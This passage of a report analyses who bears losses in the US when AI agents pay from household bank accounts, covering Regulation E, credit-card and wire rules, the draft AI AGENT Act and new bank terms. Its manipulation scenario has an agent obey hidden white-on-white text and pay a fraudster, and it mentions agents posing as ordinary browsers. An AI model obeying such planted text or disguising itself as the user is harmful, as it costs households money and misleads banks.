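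The rival explanation is that banks restricted agents to protect their cheapest funding. The restrictions came a few weeks after Muse's launch, as lenders were telling regulators that agents could move idle deposits to better-paying products. Albu reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, or 16% of their liabilities, and that paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, close to half of the banks' combined annual earnings. Apollo's chief economist argues that a large outflow would also weaken the funding that banks use for loans. The sums are small for one household, which would earn $120 a year at 3% on a $4,000 balance.

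The $47 billion is better read as an upper limit than a forecast. Non-interest-bearing deposits include money that businesses keep for payroll and suppliers, which a household's agent cannot move, and many households would leave their cash where it is whatever an agent suggested. Blocking logins also does not stop a household from moving its money. If the household opens a savings account elsewhere, the new bank can use the old account's numbers to transfer the $4,000, and the old bank would normally process the debit.

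Both explanations are probably true. The industry was complaining about liability well before Muse existed. In August 2025, American Bankers Association president Rob Nichols was calling for "a robust liability regime" for unauthorised activity and data breaches (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The banks' concern about deposits is equally well documented, because they raised it with regulators themselves. Their actions after they settle the liability question will reveal more about their motives than their current statements. If Bank of America then lets an agent pay the electricity company but not move savings to a rival, fraud will be a poor explanation for the restriction. JPMorgan is meanwhile building its own cash-sweeping tool, Smart Cash, which would give it more say over where customers' money goes.

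Albu reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions and that officials think the law may need clarifying on how a customer authorises an autonomous system to transact. A household that disagrees with its bank has little recourse other than switching banks.

### Entering with the customer's password

Some providers may have their agents log in anyway, with the customer's credentials and permission. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, forbids access to a computer "without authorization", and US courts have had to decide whose authorisation counts.

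The leading decision concerns Power Ventures, a company that let people manage several social networks in one place. Its users gave it permission to enter their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power got around the block. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after receiving the letter. The judges compared Power to someone whose friend lends them the key to a safe deposit box. If that person brings a shotgun to the bank and gets thrown out, they need the bank's permission as well as the friend's to go back in.

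Amazon relied on similar reasoning when it sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the agent passed itself off as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting on a user's instructions has the same permissions as the user. In March 2026 a federal judge in California found that Amazon would probably win and issued a preliminary order requiring Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit paused the order later that month.

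A bank that publicly bars outside agents and blocks those it detects is in much the same position as Facebook was. The legal risk falls mainly on the agent provider, which has to decide whether to keep trying to get in. It helps the provider that Congress gave bank customers a right to their account data, through a representative if they wish, and gave Amazon's customers nothing comparable. That right, in Section 1033, does not cover payments, so it might support an agent that only reads account data but would not help one that sends money.

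### Senator Warner's draft

A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would give users the right to let an agent in without the platform's permission. Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The details below come from the June discussion draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026).

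The draft AI AGENT Act would let each user of a large online platform appoint a "custodial user agent", software with the user's express, limited and revocable authority, to act there "on the same terms as a user". Platforms would have to maintain an interface for these agents. The draft's definition of a provider includes personal finance services, and the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) names online banking as an example. The duty applies only to a product or service with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in at least one month of the past year. A few of the biggest banks might qualify, depending on whether the count includes all customers or only app users, but the duty would not cover credit unions.

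Agent providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A platform could refuse an agent if its provider had not registered, if it had repeatedly facilitated fraud, or if its user had withdrawn consent. The platform could also set security standards, which it would have to file with the FTC. It would have to explain each refusal and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days, and the provider could appeal. The platform could charge fees for use above a reasonable level, in proportion to its cost and risk. A bank that gave its own agent a connection would have to offer competing agents an equivalent one, which would affect JPMorgan if its in-house tools became an agent.

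None of these grounds covers a ban on all outside agents, like those of October, but a ban on agents that use the customer's password might be allowed. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and acts as the user, because its drafters assume agents will connect through a separate channel.

The draft is also weak on enforcement against banks. It leaves enforcement to the FTC under its existing jurisdiction, and the law that created the FTC exempts banks from most of its authority. The drafters removed a similar exemption for telecommunications carriers but did not mention banks. The CFPB and the two main federal bank regulators named in the draft would help write the regulations, but the text gives them no power to enforce the access right. Unless the drafters change this, a bank that ignored the law might face few consequences.

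In return for access, agents would owe their users duties of care and loyalty that no contract could waive. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss when an agent acts without authority. The draft sets up a working group to consider fraud, misuse and "genuine mistake" by agents, but its task is to prevent harm to businesses and the government, not to households. In the mistake case, the bill would have let the household give the agent access but added no right to recover the $2,160.

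## When US law treats an agent's payment as authorised

The right to let an agent into an account and the right to a refund come from different laws. If a US household's agent pays $2,400 instead of $240, the household's claim against its bank depends on the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the CFPB's rules under the Act. Under these, a bank must refund most of an unauthorised transfer but usually doesn't have to refund any of an authorised one. Neither mentions AI agents. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling disputed card charges, found no CFPB rule or guidance on agents as of November 2026, so the household's position depends on wording that regulators wrote for stolen cards and bills paid by telephone.

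### What makes a transfer unauthorised

Regulation E applies to electronic transfers from accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, these include debit card payments, ACH transfers and person-to-person payments, such as Zelle payments. The regulation does not cover most wire transfers.

Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, an "unauthorized electronic fund transfer" is one that a person other than the consumer starts without "actual authority" and that gives the consumer no benefit. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave that person the means of access to the account, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. The definition also excludes fraud by the consumer and transfers started by the bank itself.

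The regulation defines an "access device" as any card, code or other means of access to an account that the consumer may use to start electronic transfers, such as a debit card or a PIN. The CFPB treats an online banking login as one too. A paper check is not an access device when a shop copies the account and routing numbers from it for a one-off debit, which suggests that the numbers alone are not one either.

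### When a trusted person goes too far

Suppose a woman lends her brother her debit card and PIN so that he can withdraw $50, and he withdraws $500. The bank owes her nothing. Under the official interpretation in the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives someone an access device and authority to make transfers is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority. She is protected only from transfers he makes after she tells the bank that they are no longer authorised.

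Suppose a household types its bank password into an agent's browser, and the agent pays the $240 bill as $2,400. If the agent provider is in the brother's position, the household cannot recover the extra $2,160 from the bank. A $300 limit set by the household in the agent's app would not change this, because the exception applies when someone exceeds what the customer allowed.

The household has a second difficulty in the mistake case, because the electricity company now owes it $2,160 and a bank could call that a benefit. In the conflict case, the household asked the agent to move its savings and the $4,000 is in an account in the household's name, so the transfer is plainly authorised. Any complaint about the 2% rate is against the agent provider.

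### The banks' reading and its rivals

The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (January 2026) is the fullest account of how this exception might apply to agents. The association represents US retail banks, and its paper draws on a two-day meeting with banks, card networks, technology companies, regulators and consumer groups. It warns that sharing a login or software key with an agent may count as furnishing an access device, which could leave the customer with the whole loss if the agent exceeds its authority.

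The association's members would benefit from that reading, but its paper poses the main points as questions, including what happens if someone compromises the agent, and treats the result as a gap in consumer protection. The paper also has one point of law backwards. It lists a benefit to the customer as a reason the exception would not apply, but under the regulation, a transfer that benefits the customer is not unauthorised in the first place.

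Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, from a law firm that advises financial technology companies, is more definite, calling the dispute between customer and bank "largely settled". It says a customer who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for the resulting transactions. It makes exceptions where the customer had told the bank that the third party's authority was revoked, or where the bank breached its own security procedures.

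Some bank lawyers fear the opposite result. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns banks that they may end up bearing the cost of agents' errors. He imagines an agent that buys 260 chicken nuggets with a customer's debit card, and asks whether the customer was "fraudulently induced" to hand over the card on the understanding that the agent would not buy 260 of anything. This matters because an access device obtained by fraud does not count as furnished. The argument could work against a provider that knowingly lied about what its agent would do, but an honest provider whose agent misreads a decimal point has made a mistake, not committed fraud.

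The customer has a better argument if the agent never had the password. An access device must be something "that may be used by the consumer", and a token that a bank issues for one agent's software arguably doesn't qualify, because the household cannot use it. The association would disagree, because it puts software keys in the same category as passwords. If the token is not an access device, the exception does not apply and the case depends on whether the agent had actual authority. A recorded mandate with a $300 limit would then be strong evidence that the agent had no authority to send $2,400. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes how Google's payment protocol for agents creates such a record by requiring cryptographic signatures that tie a purchase to the limits the customer stated.

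An ACH debit made with only the account and routing numbers raises the same possibility. If two agents made the same mistake with the same bill, the household might therefore have a claim against its bank only where it had not given the agent its password. Even then, the claim could fail if the household benefited from the payment.

### Whether an agent is a "person"

The exception covers only access devices given to a person, which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, so a household might argue that the exception cannot apply because it gave its password to a program.

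This argument fails because the main test also requires "a person other than the consumer" to have started the transfer. If nobody but the consumer was involved, the transfer was not unauthorised. The household could win only if someone else started the payment and nobody else received the password.

"The person" more naturally means the agent provider. A corporation is a person under the regulation, and a provider that runs the agent on its own computers controls the session from which the order comes. ChatGPT's login form keeps the password from the model, but that should not matter, because the password is still used to log in through a browser on OpenAI's side.

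An agent that runs on the household's own laptop, with no company operating it, looks more like a tool. On that view, the household made the $2,400 payment itself, as if it had typed the wrong figure. The bank wins the mistake case on either view, so Goodwin's confidence about that case is justified, at least for agents that use the customer's login.

The result is different when the account-holding bank supplies the agent. Under the official comments, a consumer is not liable for erroneous transfers made by a bank's employee. Software is not an employee, but the Act also makes a bank liable for damage caused by failing to transfer the correct amount when the customer has properly instructed it (in a neighbouring section, reproduced on the U.S. Code page for *§ 1693g. Consumer liability*). If a household tells the bank's agent to pay a $240 bill and the agent pays a different amount, the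 household has a good claim against the bank.

### The $50 and $500 limits

A customer's share of the loss from an unauthorised transfer depends on how quickly the customer reports it. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets the limits, and the stolen-access case shows how they work.

Suppose thieves take the $3,000 on a Tuesday and the household notices on Wednesday. If it tells the bank by the end of Friday, two business days after learning of the theft, it can lose at most $50, so the bank refunds at least $2,950.

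The $500 limit applies to customers who know about a theft and wait to report it. Suppose the agent provider emails the household on Monday to warn that thieves have its bank login. The household does nothing, the thieves take $3,000 on Friday, and the household calls the bank the following Monday. It can lose $500 if the bank shows that a call by Wednesday night would have prevented the transfer. If the thieves had instead taken all $3,000 on that first Monday, the household would owe only $50, because there would have been no later transfers for an earlier call to prevent.

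If a customer does not report a theft within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it, the customer's liability for thefts after that deadline has no upper limit. Suppose a statement shows the $3,000 theft but nobody reads it. The thieves take another $1,000 on day 65, and the household notices and calls the bank on day 70. It can lose $50 of the original $3,000, and all of the later $1,000 if the bank shows that a report within the 60 days would have stopped the second theft. The 60 days run whether or not anyone opens the statement, so a household that leaves its statements to an agent is relying on the agent to spot thefts.

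A customer's carelessness does not raise these limits. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* gives the example of a customer who writes a PIN on the debit card and still keeps full protection. On the same principle, choosing an agent provider with poor security does not disqualify a household from a refund. A bank can lower the limits by contract but cannot raise them, and the main card networks promise that customers will not be liable for unauthorised card payments.

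If the thieves used no access device, the $50 and $500 limits do not apply, and a customer who reports within 60 days of the statement loses nothing. A customer's lawyer might argue that this covers thieves who took over an open session on the provider's computers without seeing the password. The bank would reply that a live session is a "means of access", but the answer would usually change the customer's loss by only $50.

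### Proof and investigation

In a lawsuit over a transfer the customer says was unauthorised, the bank has to prove that it was authorised or that the conditions for charging the customer were met. This is hard for a bank that cannot tell an agent's session from the customer's own.

In practice, customers often supply the missing proof when they honestly report a mistake. A household that calls to say "my agent paid the wrong amount" has told the bank about giving someone else access, and that statement is the bank's best evidence.

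Customers can report an error to their bank by phone or in writing without filing a lawsuit. Under the rules described in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025), the bank then has 10 business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 calendar days if it first credits the account with the disputed amount. It may hold back $50 of that credit if it has reason to think the transfer was unauthorised. The 45-day limit rises to 90 days for debit card purchases in shops, transfers started abroad and accounts less than 30 days old. The bank must correct any error within one business day of finding it, and it cannot delay the investigation until the customer has filed a police report or complained to the payee.

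An "incorrect" transfer also counts as an error, even when it is authorised. The household in the mistake case can therefore also argue that paying $2,400 on a $240 bill was an error. The bank will answer that a transfer is incorrect only if it differs from the order, and that it sent exactly what the order requested. The bank is probably right, since the rules on error concern how the bank handles transfers, but the regulation does not define "incorrect".

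The claim is still worth making. The bank has to check its own records beyond the payment order, so it would see the earlier electricity payments of about $240. In a 2019 case, the CFPB found that a bank broke the rules by automatically rejecting disputes from customers who had paid the same merchant before. If the investigation takes more than 10 business days, the household gets a temporary credit of $2,160 while it continues, and the electricity company may have refunded the overpayment by the time it ends. If the bank rejects the claim, it can take the credit back, but for five business days it must honour checks and regular payments that the credit would have covered, without charging overdraft fees.

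### Logins obtained by fraud

In the CFPB's view, a customer who gives a login to a thief posing as the bank has not "furnished" it, so the resulting transfers are unauthorised. The same applies when a thief takes the login from a company the customer trusted. In one CFPB example, a fraudster hacks a merchant, lender or employer and uses account details the customer had shared with it to send money from the customer's account. The bank must treat the transfer as unauthorised and apply the $50 and $500 liability limits.

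The same answer applies when thieves steal a household's login from an agent provider instead of a lender. The household gave the login to the provider, not the thieves, and the exception covers only the person the household gave it to. The FAQs are guidance rather than regulation, but this answer follows closely from the regulation's text. It also applies to irreversible payments, because network rules that make a transfer final between banks do not reduce the customer's protection.

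### When hidden text moves the money

In the manipulation case, the household never approved the $1,500 payment, but the bank can argue that the provider started the transfer with access the household had given it. If a con man had tricked the brother who borrowed his sister's debit card, she would have no claim on the bank. The official comments make no exception for a trusted person who exceeds his authority because somebody deceived him.

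The household's best answer comes from another CFPB example, in which a fraudster hacks a customer's phone and sends money using a debit card stored in its wallet. The CFPB treats the transfer as unauthorised, even though the customer willingly set up the wallet and the wallet worked as designed. If the agent is a tool like the wallet, the fraudster who controlled it started the transfer.

Treating the agent as a tool therefore gives the household its best chance when a fraudster takes over the agent, even though the household loses on that view when the agent makes a mistake. A bank would be inconsistent if it called the agent a tool when the agent misreads a bill and a trusted person when a fraudster takes it over, and so would a household that argued the reverse.

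A court might also distinguish between deceiving an agent and taking control of it. An agent that pays a convincing fake invoice has made an error of judgment that a person could make, and federal law does little for people who are tricked into sending money themselves. Rust (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, written for the Consumer Federation of America, calls the protection for scam victims "at best thin". An agent that follows instructions hidden in white text on a white background is under a stranger's control, which is closer to the case of a hacked phone.

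Under the present wording, the bank has the stronger case when the agent runs on a provider's computers, because the provider is a person to whom the household gave the login. But the wallet example and the comment about family members were not written for software that follows instructions in the text it reads. The CFPB could settle the question by adding an example to its FAQs.

### Withdrawing permission

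The exception for shared access ends when the customer notifies the bank. Switching the agent off in its own app notifies only the provider. Changing the password may keep the agent out, but it does not count as notice to the bank. If the household disconnects the agent through the bank's own list of connected apps, the bank receives the information directly and would find it hard to deny having notice.

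Under Regulation E, customers can report a stolen card in person, by phone or in writing. A letter counts from the moment they post it, and someone else can report the theft for them. These rules cover lost and stolen devices, and the regulation does not specify whether they also apply to withdrawing an agent's permission. A cautious household would call the bank, name the agent provider and ask for written confirmation.

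After that, any payment by the agent is unauthorised, even if the provider still has a working login. The bank then bears the risk of mistaking the agent for the customer, so it has good reason to require a new password at once.

### The joint holder who never agreed

Each of the report's cases begins with a joint account. Suppose one partner gave the agent the login without the other's knowledge. Regulation E refers to "the consumer" in the singular throughout, and its definitions do not address two consumers who disagree.

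A bank would point out that either partner can normally withdraw the whole balance of a joint account alone. It could argue that the partner who set up the agent was free to send the $1,500 herself or himself, so using an agent took away no protection the other partner had. The other partner could answer that she is a consumer too, gave nobody a login and got no benefit from the payment. On that view the transfer is unauthorised with respect to her, but it is unclear whether the bank would owe her the whole $1,500 or only her share.

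The bank's argument fits better with how joint accounts work. Otherwise, any couple could reverse a payment by having the partner who had not made the arrangement complain about it. Her position is stronger for future payments. She is a consumer on the account, so her notice that the provider's transfers are no longer authorised appears to meet the wording of the exception, even if her partner wants to keep the agent. A bank that kept accepting the agent's payments after that notice would be taking a risk.

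### When the agent provider is liable directly

Regulation E can also apply to a company that does not hold the customer's money. The CFPB's *§ 1005.14 Electronic fund transfer service provider not holding consumer's account* covers a company that provides electronic transfers, issues the customer an access device for an account at a bank, and has no agreement with that bank about the access. The company must refund unauthorised transfers above the customer's liability limits, along with any overdraft fees caused by an error. Customers also get longer to report, with four business days instead of two and 90 days instead of 60. The bank loses most of its duties for transfers made through that company.

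Whether the rule applies depends mainly on whether the provider issues an access device. An agent that logs in with the household's bank password uses a device that the bank issued, so the rule would not normally apply. It could apply to a provider that gives the household its own login or approval code and then uses the ACH network to pull money from the bank. The official comments give the example of a company that issues a code for telephone transfers, which it carries out through ACH from an account at another bank. An agent that takes transfer instructions by chat instead of telephone fits this description quite well. General ACH rules do not count as an agreement with the bank, so they would not exempt the provider.

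The special rule does not apply to debit card payments, because the card network's rules are an agreement between the provider and the bank. A provider that issues an access device and agrees to provide transfers can still count as a "financial institution" under the regulation, in which case both it and the bank must investigate errors. The *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025), a guide for developers from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists the duties of providers that do not hold the account among the points to check before launch.

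The October 2026 restrictions therefore have an unexpected side effect. When a bank refuses to sign agreements with agent providers, a provider that issues its own access device is more likely to be solely liable. That isn't necessarily better for the household, because a start-up that thieves have just breached may be less able than JPMorgan to refund $2,950.

An agent provider that counts as a financial institution would also be in a weaker position when its agent makes a mistaken payment. It could not easily argue that the household had furnished it with an access device, because the provider itself had issued the device. The payment would look like an incorrect transfer by the institution, which the provider would have to correct. No regulator has yet applied these rules to an agent provider, so households may have to rely on contract or agency law.

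### Credit cards

Credit cards come under a different law, the Truth in Lending Act, and the CFPB's Regulation Z. The card issuer has to prove that a charge was authorised. If it was not, the cardholder owes at most $50, even if thieves took a stored card number from the agent provider.

For an agent's own errors, Regulation Z's definition is less favourable to the cardholder. A charge is authorised if the user had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct leads others to reasonably believe that the user may act, whatever the cardholder and user agreed in private. For example, an electricity company that receives valid card details from a household's agent has no reason to suspect a private $300 limit. Goodwin thinks the standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

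Cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, a remedy that bank transfers lack. They can do this regardless of who authorised the charge, and the CFPB does not require them to contact the seller first. If the fraudster in the manipulation case takes the $1,500 by credit card for work nobody did, the household can dispute the charge because the work was not delivered.

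In the mistake case, however, it is unclear whether the household can treat the extra $2,160 as a service "not delivered as agreed", because the electricity company did deliver the electricity. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) predicts that dissatisfied customers will try chargebacks when agents buy the wrong thing, and Goodwin warns shops that some customers will claim a delivery problem when they simply regret the purchase. The $2,400 remains in the household's bank account while the dispute continues.

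### Wire transfers

Households have the least protection on wires. The Act's definitions, printed with the U.S. Code's *§ 1693. Congressional findings and declaration of purpose*, exclude transfers through systems that move money between banks and are "not designed primarily to transfer funds on behalf of a consumer". The National Consumer Law Center's *Strategies to Prevent Payment Fraud* (2025) notes that the Act never names wires. Regulation E interprets the exclusion to cover Fedwire and similar systems, so the CFPB might be able to narrow it without a new law.

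For now, state law governs wires through Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form. The bank and the customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a code sent by text. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. An agent that holds the password and can read the text messages will pass this check, so the household bears the loss whether the agent made a mistake or was manipulated.

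Under Article 4A, a customer can avoid liability by proving that the order came neither from someone entrusted with making payments nor from someone who got the security details from a source the customer controlled. In the stolen-access case, the thieves were not entrusted with anything, but they got the login from a provider the household had chosen. It is doubtful that the provider's computers count as a source the household "controlled", but the household would have to prove that they don't. It could lose the full $3,000 if the thieves used a wire, compared with $50 if they used Zelle.

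### The cases by payment type

The table covers cases where an outside agent uses a login or card the household gave it, and the household reports any theft within two business days. "Settled" means that the rules or official guidance give a clear answer, even if no court has applied them to an AI agent.

| Case | Bank transfer or debit card | Credit card | Wire transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake: $2,160 too much | Household bears the loss unless the payee refunds it. **Nearly settled** | Household probably owes the charge, but may be able to dispute the excess. **Open** | Household bears the loss unless the payee refunds it. **Settled** |
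| Manipulation: $1,500 | Household probably bears the loss. **Open** | Household can dispute a charge for goods or services it never received. **Settled** | Household bears the loss if the bank followed the agreed security procedure. **Nearly settled** |
| Stolen access: $3,000 | Household loses at most $50. **Settled** | Household loses at most $50. **Settled** | Household may lose the full $3,000. **Open** |

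## Bank terms that make customers liable for their agents

Federal law does not settle who pays when hidden text makes an agent send $1,500 to a fraudster, but several US banks make the customer liable in their customer agreements. Citi added a section on outside agents to its online banking agreement in November 2026. According to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a post on a consultant's blog, PNC and Citizens also hold customers liable for what agents do with their accounts. Wells Fargo's terms reportedly took effect on 24 November. JPMorgan Chase had already included terms on AI agents in an agreement dated 18 March, almost six months before Muse launched.

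Bank agreements differ on customers' liability for their agents, especially when an agent is hacked, more than *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) suggests. It sums up the banks' message as customers being "on their own" if an agent makes a mistake or gets hacked.

### What customers agree to

Citi (2026) cautions customers against using any outside agent on its website or app. If a customer uses one anyway, Citi will treat everything it does as authorised, even when a payment contradicts what the customer told the agent. The customer must monitor the agent and is responsible for misread instructions, unintended actions and payments beyond the agent's authority. Citi disclaims any obligation to investigate whether the agent's actions were valid. Its definition of an agent includes software that acts "non-autonomously", which is wide enough to cover an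 ordinary budgeting app that logs in with the customer's password.

Under the new Section H, if a login that the customer gave to an agent is "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed", Citi will also treat whatever anyone does with it as authorised. On that wording, Citi would treat the theft of $3,000 in the stolen-access case as authorised by the household.

Under JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), the bank will rely on an agent's instructions "as if they were taken by you personally", and customers assume "the entire risk" of fraudulent use of their login. Customers who withdraw an agent's permission must keep proof that they did so in time and provide it on request. Customers must also cover the bank's losses and legal costs if an agent's mistake leads someone else to make a claim against the bank.

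Bank of America is much more generous than Citi on theft. Its *Online Banking Service Agreement* (2026), in effect since 19 October, follows Regulation E in making a customer who lets another person use the login liable for that person's transactions until the customer tells the bank to stop them. But a transaction counts as unauthorised if the password was "lost, stolen, compromised, or used without your permission", and a customer who reports it within 60 days of the statement owes nothing. If thieves used a login stolen from an agent provider, a Bank of America household that reported promptly would get back all $3,000, while under Citi's wording it would get nothing.

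### The ban on waiving rights

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits the effect of such terms, because no agreement between a consumer and anyone else may waive a right that the Act gives the consumer. An agreement can still give the consumer more protection than the Act does, and a consumer can give up a right as part of settling an actual dispute.

The CFPB has already applied this ban to shared logins. In its FAQs on electronic transfers, it says a bank cannot rely on a clause that removes the liability limits because a customer shared account information with a third party, and that trying to restrict consumers' rights in this way itself violates the Act. The FAQ predates today's agents, but the clause it describes is almost identical to Citi's leak clause.

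For transfers the Act covers, a liability clause either repeats the law or has no effect. In the mistake case it mostly repeats the law, because a customer who gives someone a login already bears the loss when that person exceeds their authority. Even without Section H, Citi could refuse to refund the $2,160.

The manipulation case is harder because the law is unclear. If a court decided that the fraudster had started the $1,500 transfer, Section H could not make it authorised. Citi might argue that the household had agreed in advance that the agent's actions were authorised, but this argument is weak. Regulation E's test is whether the person who started the transfer had "actual authority", which depends on what the household allowed the agent or its provider to do. A promise to the bank does not give a fraudster authority to use the account.

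Citi does not distinguish between a login that an agent provider shares and one that thieves steal from the provider. If the provider gives a household's login to a contractor that runs its browsers, and the contractor's software pays the wrong amount, a bank could plausibly argue that the household's permission for the provider to act extended to the contractor. That argument would not cover thieves who break into the provider's computers, because nobody gave them permission.

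The terms on investigation and proof are open to the same challenge. Citi may decline to check an agent's authority before it makes a payment, but once a customer reports an error, the Act requires the bank to investigate, and no agreement can remove that duty. JPMorgan Chase can ask a customer for proof that they withdrew an agent's permission, but the bank still bears the burden of proof in a lawsuit over an unauthorised transfer.

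Both banks include wording that defers to the law, which could help them argue that they never meant to waive anything. Citi makes customers responsible for an agent's errors "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law", but that exception is in the sentence on errors, not the one on leaked logins. Under JPMorgan Chase's agreement, a clause that conflicts with the law will be adjusted to comply with it, and the *Terms of use* for the bank's website preserve its legal obligations to clients. Neither limit appears in JPMorgan Chase's terms on AI agents.

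### The stolen-access case with and without the new term

Suppose thieves breach the agent provider, use the stored login to send themselves $3,000 by Zelle, and the household tells Citi the next day. The household would lose at most $50 without Section H. Citi could use Section H to classify the transfer as authorised and refuse a refund, but the law would still entitle the household to at least $2,950.

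An older version of Citi's *Terms & Conditions* has no section on AI agents, but it already treated any access with valid codes as authorised, whoever was using them. The Act overrode that clause for stolen logins too. Section H mainly adds an explicit statement about agents, which makes it easier for Citi's staff to reject a claim and for a customer to give up on one.

The Act does not cover every way of taking the money:

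| How the thieves take the $3,000 | Household's loss without Section H | Household's loss under Section H as written |
|---|---|---|
| Zelle, ACH or debit card, from a household account | $50 at most | $3,000 |
| Wire, from a household account | Up to $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Any transfer from a business account | Up to $3,000 | $3,000 |

In the Zelle row, the Act should produce the $50 result whatever the customer agreed to. For wires, banks cannot contract away the household's right under Article 4A to prove that the thieves got the login from a source the household did not control. Thieves with only a password may also have trouble sending a wire, because Citi's agreement provides for an additional check, such as a phone call or an authorisation code.

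Section H has the most effect on business accounts, which the Act does not protect. Some households are exposed to it without realising it, because Citi lets a customer reach business and household accounts through one login, at the customer's "sole risk". A self-employed person who gives an agent that login gives it access to both accounts, but the $50 limit covers only the household account.

### What banks can still decide by contract

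A bank can forbid customers to share passwords, as Citi does. It can also block agents, as several banks did in October, or stop providing online banking. JPMorgan Chase reserves the right to cut off customers if it thinks their use of an outside agent puts security at risk. A household without online access has to bank by phone, by post or at a branch. But a bank cannot also make the customer bear the loss from a theft, because sharing a password against the rules is hard to distinguish from writing a PIN on a card, which does not reduce a customer's protection.

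Under Citi's terms, a customer who gives an agent account access also authorises the bank to disclose sensitive personal information to it. Citi's privacy notice does not cover what the agent's provider does with that information.

### The banks' case

Banks argue that they have little control over a customer's agent because they did not choose it, cannot inspect it and in many cases did not know it was there. JPMorgan Chase tells customers that it does not review or certify agents' security. In June, five months before Citi changed its agreement, Faulkner wrote in Digital Transactions that banks cannot reliably tell a customer from the customer's agent, and advised them to decide which agent actions to allow and which to make customers liable for. If customers have to pay for an agent's mistakes, they have a reason to choose a careful agent and to limit what it can do.

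This argument works reasonably well for mistakes, because the household chose the agent, gave it the job and can ask the electricity company for its money back. It is much weaker for breaches. A household cannot audit the security of a company like Meta, and it cannot know that its login has been stolen from a provider until the provider reports the breach or money disappears.

A large bank could also refund the household and then claim the money from the agent provider. JPMorgan Chase's website terms, for example, require anyone who accesses the data of accounts they do not own to cover the bank's losses, including losses from a breach of their own systems. The bank might have to litigate over whether a provider accepted those terms merely by having its agent log in, but it is better equipped to do that than a household that has just lost $3,000.

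The liability terms also give households little reason to choose safer agents. JPMorgan Chase requires agents to identify themselves and to answer truthfully when asked whether they are human. An agent that complies is easier for the bank to monitor and stop than one that poses as the customer, but the customer accepts the same liability for both.

Banks themselves had described the matter as unsettled. In January, the Consumer Bankers Association wrote only that the Act's limits on liability "may not apply" when agents are involved. In June, Representative Bill Foster asked at a hearing what would happen when an agent's payment went wrong. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, wrote in *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) that regulators and Congress should consider the issue. By November, some banks had acted without waiting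 for either.

### The exemption for Citi's own tools

Section H does not apply to AI tools that Citi provides, even if another company built them. A customer comparing Citi's assistant with an outside agent would therefore see a warning and a list of liabilities only for the outside agent. Critics can fairly say that this favours the bank's own products.

Part of the difference comes from the law, however. The Act makes a bank liable for sending the wrong amount, and Citi accepts that liability elsewhere in its agreement. It could not lawfully apply Section H to such a mistake by its own assistant. The leak clause is harder to defend, because the Act protects customers equally whether their login was stolen from the bank or from an outside company.

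Banks' own tools do not always come with better terms. Bank of America's assistant, Erica, can pay bills and start transfers. It chooses from prepared answers and uses no generative AI. The bank treats anything said to Erica as authorised, "even if another voice or person initiated or completed" the transaction. The bank also expects customers to check on screen that Erica has interpreted their requests correctly. If a burglar with an unlocked phone told Erica to send $1,500, the ban on waivers would limit the authorisation clause as it limits Citi's.

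### Contesting a refusal

A household that sues successfully under the Act can recover its loss, between $100 and $1,000 in additional damages, and its lawyer's fees. Many customers have agreed to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America allow customers to opt out of arbitration within 60 days and to use small claims court, which would be the simplest route for a $2,950 claim in states whose limit is high enough.

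Bank of America added its arbitration clause this year. The National Consumer Law Center's *Bank of America Customers Should Opt-out and Consider Changing Banks* (2026) criticises the clause for keeping customers out of court and preventing them from suing as a group. The restriction on group suits matters for agents because one breach at a provider could affect thousands of accounts at once. Under Bank of America's rules, when 25 or more customers bring similar claims with coordinated lawyers, each side picks 15 cases to go first and the others wait. The rulings are confidential and set no precedent, so if an arbitrator decided that a manipulated agent's payment was unauthorised, the next customer with the same problem would not learn of the decision.

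Regulators can act without waiting for a customer to sue. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were looking into whether lenders' liability policies on agents were unfair to customers. The CFPB's existing answer on shared logins gives them a clear starting point for leaked logins, but much less guidance on agents that make mistakes.

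### Robinhood and American Express

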